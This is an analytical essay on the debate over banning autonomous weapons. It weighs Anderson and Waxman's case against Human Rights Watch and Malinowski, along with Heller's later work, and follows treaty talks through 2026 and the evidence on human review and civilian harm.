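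Anderson and Waxman thought that responsible armies could postpone the hardest programming problems. Early weapons could follow fixed rules, such as holding fire or referring the decision to an operator whenever they detected a person within a set distance of the target. Lawyers would join at the design stage, before engineers had settled on an architecture that was hard to change.

The openness that Anderson and Waxman had urged on the US government since 2012 was part of this plan. Other countries, especially those developing such weapons, would compare their standards with the American ones, and common practices would develop from these exchanges. Anderson and Waxman did not expect complete agreement, and the resulting norms would not necessarily be binding.

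Wittes thought that existing law already covered most of what a ban would do. States may not use a robot that cannot respect distinction and proportionality, so in his view a ban on development would add only a guess that no robot will ever be able to. But a weapon review depends on the good faith and skill of the government that wants the weapon. The Hoover essay predicted that someone, perhaps in China or Russia, would build and sell a crude system that fires at anyone shooting and takes no account of civilians nearby. It described such weapons as "much easier to create than lawful ones".

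Malinowski used this scenario, which had also appeared in the Policy Review essay, to argue for a treaty. He said that if the United States might face weapons it considered unlawful to use itself, this was the classic situation in which it should want a treaty against them. He also doubted that Russian and Chinese generals would be "eager to share codes and trade notes" with NATO, and asked why they would follow a voluntary standard if they would break a treaty.

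Anderson and Waxman had no good answer to that. Their plan has one advantage when others refuse to cooperate, because it leaves the United States free to build defences. But this serves American security and does nothing for civilians facing someone else's crude robot. Malinowski also warned that once armies and industries had invested in the weapons, turning back would be difficult, if not impossible.

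### The record to 2026

In December 2012 Anderson wrote on Opinio Juris, and at greater length on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the call for a ban was unlikely to gain much support. He thought it might prompt like-minded organisations to mount a campaign like the one against landmines in the 1990s, but that few people outside Human Rights Watch's circle found the report persuasive. He expected the real policy to come from the Pentagon and from informal talks among governments, in which technologically advanced Asian allies might matter more than NATO.

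Anderson underestimated the campaign. In 2023 the members of the weapons convention told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, by consensus and without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states backed the group's draft as a basis for negotiation, according to a tally from the campaign's side, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month the convention's 128 members accepted a non-binding text, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough.

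Support was even wider at the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's members to start negotiating an instrument. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), an article from the advocacy group Lex International, listed the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, but not China. The resolution called for negotiations rather than the sweeping ban of 2012, and Norway, for one, was asking for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations.

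Anderson was much more accurate about who would resist. When the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia delayed it by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, NPR reported. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" as the last obstacle. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

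The countries in the UN talks have until 2028 to reach a result, and they left open whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who praised a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed a step forward. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduced the ministry's statement beside a much gloomier news report.

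The prediction that bad actors would cheat remains untested, because there is still no treaty for them to break. Anderson and Waxman had portrayed the United States as the law-abiding country that a ban would leave exposed to less scrupulous ones. The United States complicated that picture in October 2026, when it voted with Russia and North Korea to prevent negotiations from starting.

Reuters reported that some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters of the landmine treaty did this in the 1990s. Negotiating this way would free the talks from the consensus rule, but it would probably also produce the kind of treaty Anderson and Waxman predicted, one without the biggest military powers.

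Anderson and Waxman's programme has made some progress. The Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, keeping both the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review. The following month the State Department issued a non-binding declaration on military AI that calls for legal reviews, among other safeguards. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Russia shares the American preference for voluntary guidelines over a binding protocol, according to Løvold, but that falls far short of the exchange of standards they had hoped for.

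## Whether machines could spare civilians, and whether a human must decide

Anderson and Waxman also argued that a ban would do harm even if every state obeyed it, because machines don't feel the anger, panic and fatigue that lead soldiers to kill civilians. In their Hoover essay, they added that machines might also need less force. If a future weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, a treaty that stopped its development would lead to deaths that the weapon would have prevented, though nobody could tell which deaths those were.

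Benjamin Wittes wrote in December 2012 that a ban on all autonomous weapons protects civilians only if people do better than machines in every possible use. If machines do better in even a few uses, he argued, armies should employ them only in those.

Suppose that in 100 attacks at sea and 100 in a city, soldiers would wrongly hit civilians in 10 attacks in each setting, while machines would do so in 6 at sea and 20 in the city.

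| Policy (all numbers invented) | Errors at sea | Errors in the city | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban: soldiers everywhere | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Machines everywhere | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Machines only where they do better | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Here a ban is worse than careful use but better than careless use, so the choice depends partly on how armies would use the weapons. Anderson and Waxman trusted legal reviews to keep responsible armies close to careful use.

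Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could write the rules for this. In a reply published in Wittes (2013), *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*, he pointed out that battlefields change. A robot programmed to attack people in enemy uniform might meet children wearing jackets taken from dead soldiers. Enemy troops might seize pickup trucks while civilians were fleeing in their own. In the invented example, the machines at sea lose their advantage if 29 or more of their 100 attacks are as confusing as those in the city. That margin is comfortable for hunting submarines, but not for fighting in a village that may fill with refugees.

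### Whether machines will ever be good enough

Anderson responded to the claim that machines would never be able to apply the laws of war by asking whether "never" meant fifty years, a hundred or two hundred. In April 2013, he wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that Human Rights Watch might be right, "but how does it know"? He respected its expertise in other areas but saw no reason to treat a human rights group as an authority on future technology.

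*Losing Humanity* is more cautious in places than Anderson suggested. Human Rights Watch called its legal analysis an "initial evaluation" and concluded that the weapons "would appear to be incapable" of following the main rules. It said it was "highly unlikely" that anyone could program a robot in advance for every situation. In a statement printed by Wittes (2013) in *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, Malinowski likewise said machines were "unlikely ever" to make the judgements required of ethical soldiers.

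But Human Rights Watch showed no such caution in its passages on human qualities. It wrote that the weapons "inherently lack" the qualities the law requires, and that even a machine with human-like cognition would lack compassion and the ability to understand people. "Never" therefore fairly summarizes what it said about understanding and compassion, but is too strong for some of what it said about programming.

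Anderson was right to be suspicious of such forecasts. Few people in 2012 expected general-purpose AI to become as good as it now is at interpreting pictures and conversation. But the report also made an argument about timing that his question does not answer. Human Rights Watch thought robotics would almost certainly advance faster than artificial intelligence, so armies would probably field these weapons before anyone knew whether machines could reason well enough to use them lawfully. Someone could believe machines will be good enough in 2050 and still worry about the ones armies buy in 2030. Anderson and Waxman conceded in the Hoover essay that fully autonomous weapons might never meet the required standards.

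Anderson also suggested a better argument to his opponents at Human Rights Watch. He advised them to stop predicting the future and appeal to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a risky technology. They could then argue that disaster was overwhelmingly likely and would be extremely grave, and that the benefits were so improbable that a ban would give up almost nothing.

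Anderson thought this would be "modestly more defensible" but "still wildly wrong", and referred readers to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Sunstein objects to strong forms of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too. Here, the risk is to the civilians a better weapon would have spared. That is a good reply to the version Anderson proposed, because the claim that a ban gives up almost nothing is itself a prediction.

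A milder argument for a ban is harder to dismiss. States can repeal a ban if the technology turns out well, but armies rarely give up weapons they have come to depend on, so someone who is unsure might prefer to start with a ban. Anderson and Waxman could answer that if states also banned development, nobody would find out how well the technology worked. But this supports allowing research and doesn't show that armies should be free to use the results.

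### Compassion

Human Rights Watch accepted "some merit" in the point about fear and rage, but replied that emotions also protect civilians. It gave the example of a child pointing a gun. The law might allow a soldier to shoot, but a soldier who thought of his own children might hold fire and try to capture the child.

Anderson found this argument peculiar coming from an organisation whose war reporting so often describes what soldiers do out of fear or a desire for vengeance. He asked why it had emphasised only the admirable emotions.

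This is a fair criticism, but we cannot judge from Human Rights Watch's records which emotions matter more overall, because investigators go where civilians have died, and hardly anyone writes a report when a soldier decides not to fire. Programmers could imitate some of this restraint, for instance by preventing a weapon from firing at anyone who might be a child. But they would have to anticipate each case, and their government would have to want the restriction.

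In a 2023 article, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller went further than Anderson. He argued that compassion is irrelevant to whether a soldier complies with the laws of war, and that the harm done by anger and stress far outweighs the benefits of compassion. The first point holds for the child with the gun, since shooting the child might be lawful. But it also means that a machine could follow the law perfectly and still kill people whom a soldier would have spared.

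### Whether a human must decide

Some opponents would reject these weapons no matter how few mistakes they made. The philosopher Peter Asaro held that a human must be involved in choosing and attacking a target, and the ethicist Wendell Wallach called a machine's decision to kill wrong in itself. Anderson disagreed, but said on The Volokh Conspiracy that he understood the arguments for their view. To him, compliance with the laws of war was what mattered, and whether a human or a machine achieved it was just the "package".

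Anderson was offering a rival principle here rather than a refutation. He and Waxman came close to admitting this in the Hoover essay, where they described the opposing view as a principle that people either accept or don't. They did add a practical difficulty, which is that automation advances in steps, so anyone who insists on a human decision has to say how much of it must be human.

Malinowski appealed to readers' feelings by asking them to imagine learning that a computer had judged the death of someone they loved proportionate to the value of a military target. Many people would find this worse than learning that an officer had made the judgment, even if the officer was more likely to be wrong.

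Heller answered such objections by arguing that machines don't really decide anything. In his view, they carry out targeting rules that people have given them, so a human has already decided to kill. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, questioned whether programming a system whose exact effects nobody can know is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller's answer is more convincing for narrow instructions, such as an order to destroy a particular type of radar, than for broad ones, where the programmers may have had nothing like the eventual victim in mind.

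Anderson and Waxman expected driverless cars to change people's minds. In their November 2015 post, they discussed a car that must either hit a school bus or drive into a wall and kill its passengers. American law does not require a human driver to make that sacrifice, but a programmer could decide in advance that the car should. They thought people who grew up trusting such cars would demand, "as a moral matter", that armies use similar technology to reduce the harm of war. Anderson and Waxman saw the issue as largely a question of how well the systems worked.

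The comparison shows that people will let machines make some life-and-death choices. But designers want a car to avoid killing anyone and a weapon to kill the right person, so someone could consistently accept driverless cars and reject autonomous weapons. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and Waymo, the largest operator, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Over the same years, support for international rules on autonomous weapons has grown. Anderson and Waxman were writing about future generations, so they may yet be right, but there is little sign of the demand they predicted.

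### Criminal responsibility and easier wars

Human Rights Watch considered who could be held responsible for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon. A commander could be responsible for deploying it recklessly, but otherwise might have had no way to foresee or stop what it did. A programmer would usually lack criminal intent. Victims would struggle to sue a foreign manufacturer, and punishing the robot would be pointless.

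Anderson and Waxman answered in the Hoover essay that courts could still hold people responsible for grossly improper design or deployment. They added that code might even make decisions easier to examine, because it records value judgements that would otherwise exist only in someone's head. They mainly argued that the laws of war protect people best when they bind a whole side, through its planning and its rules for using force. They did not want to give up weapons that might save lives just so that there would always be a person to prosecute.

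This argument is persuasive if the weapons do save lives. But the threat of prosecution also saves lives by deterring crimes, and the essay does not account for the loss of that deterrence. The accountability gap may be smaller than Human Rights Watch feared. Heller considers it significantly overstated, and Marta Bo, who criticised him in Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*, also disputes that there will always be a gap.

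The campaign also worried that leaders would go to war more readily if they had fewer soldiers to lose. In their first critique of *Losing Humanity*, Anderson and Waxman replied that a ban on these grounds would hold soldiers and civilians hostage, denying them a more humane way of fighting in order to restrain politicians. They added that the objection would apply to weapons already used from a distance, and that leaders can use too much force but also too little, for instance when others are committing atrocities.

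The hostage argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to keep soldiers in danger to restrain their leaders. But Human Rights Watch also worried about civilians in the additional wars. In the invented example, using machines only where they do better reduces errors from 20 to 16. If the army then launches 25 per cent more attacks in each setting, the total returns to 20. Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, calls the worry about easier wars the most persuasive objection to them, though he agrees with Anderson and Waxman that it applies to modern weapons generally.

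### Remote control and the human veto

Malinowski's most effective reply was that armies could have the benefits of robots without making them autonomous. In his second December 2012 response, printed by Wittes, he acknowledged that robots don't panic or tire, can approach a target without fearing for their lives, and process information quickly, but he argued that a remotely controlled robot has the same advantages. He asked why anyone would not want a person to check before a robot fires, once it has identified a target and calculated the likely harm.

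Wittes answered this by imagining a small, quiet robot watching a terrorist leader who keeps his family around him as protection. The robot waits until he is far enough from everyone else, then strikes faster than a human operator could. Wittes also imagined a Hellfire missile that crashes harmlessly if it calculates in flight that the risk to civilians has become too high.

Both examples show how a machine's speed could save civilians, but in both a person has already chosen the target. The missile can only call off an attack that people ordered, and hardly anyone would object to that. The hovering robot is a harder case because it decides when to kill, though Malinowski later conceded that such a strike might be lawful. Neither example shows that civilians would benefit if machines also chose whom to attack.

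Anderson and Waxman's own reasons for removing the operator were that enemies can jam the link and that the link may be too slow. Removing the operator for these reasons mainly gives a military advantage. It directly protects civilians in missile defence, where a delay could let a warhead through, but Malinowski had already excluded missile defence from the proposed ban.

A human veto could make a large difference in the invented example. Suppose machines operate in both settings and make 26 errors, and a person reviews every attack. A reviewer who approves everything prevents none of those errors. Catching 10 would match the policy of using machines only where they do better, and catching half would leave 13, fewer than under any policy in the table.

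Reviewers may well fall short of that, because people tend to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. A mistaken veto usually lets an enemy survive when the weapon is aimed at people, but in missile defence it could lead to civilian deaths.

### Civilian harm so far

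There is little evidence on these questions. The best known comes from AI-assisted targeting, in which software suggests targets and people approve the strikes. Israel has used two such systems, Lavender and Gospel, in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, although they knew Lavender was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts checked targets independently.

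If the officers were right, the review was close to a formality. But their account does not show how many deaths the software caused. According to the same officers, commanders permitted strikes that they expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. People set that limit, and a more accurate program would not have changed it.

There is even less evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Heller's 2023 article lists Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine as places where forces had used weapons with an autonomous mode, but he notes in a footnote that it is unclear whether two of the drones in Ukraine ever operated fully autonomously. His later reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), cites a New York Times report on a Ukrainian drone that locked on to a man and followed him by itself, but this was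 a manufacturer's demonstration and nobody was hurt. News reports also use "autonomous" loosely, which makes it hard to sort casualties by who or what chose the target.

Remotely piloted drones are a test of Malinowski's alternative. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, killing almost 150 people, and called the killings crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on camera. Anderson was right that a human decision does not guarantee humane conduct, but an autonomous drone programmed by the same commanders would probably have been no better.

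### Heller and his critics

A decade later, Heller's exchange with Schwarz, Renic and Bo took up Anderson's argument about the "package". Anderson had called himself agnostic about what machines would be able to do. Heller predicts that they will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers, because psychological research shows how badly people judge under stress. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complied at least as well as human soldiers, and would require any state wanting to use it to prove this.

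Schwarz and Renic replied that developers often train these systems on limited or unsuitable data, and that companies with a financial interest exaggerate what the systems can do. Bo doubted that anyone could compare machines with people without reliable figures for human error. She also thought it was the wrong comparison, since many states prefer to combine people and machines rather than replace one with the other.

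Heller accepted much of this but said that soldiers have similar problems, since no army can prepare them for every situation and no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. He also argued that the law mostly relies on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, which machines could learn to recognise. His argument is plausible for distinction, but less so for proportionality, which requires someone to weigh lives against military advantage.

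Heller conceded that human judgement is needed in one of Human Rights Watch's examples, in which a mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He also thought that machines might take decades to match soldiers in close fighting in dense cities, and might never do so, but that they could do better in the air and at sea fairly soon.

Heller concluded that humans should review an autonomous weapon's decisions only if the weapon cannot be trusted. This goes too far for weapons aimed at people. Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers will make some, and a reviewer who catches a few of them still saves lives. An army would need a good reason to give up this review, such as evidence that the delay it caused was killing civilians. Heller's rule does not require such evidence, only that the weapon comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do.
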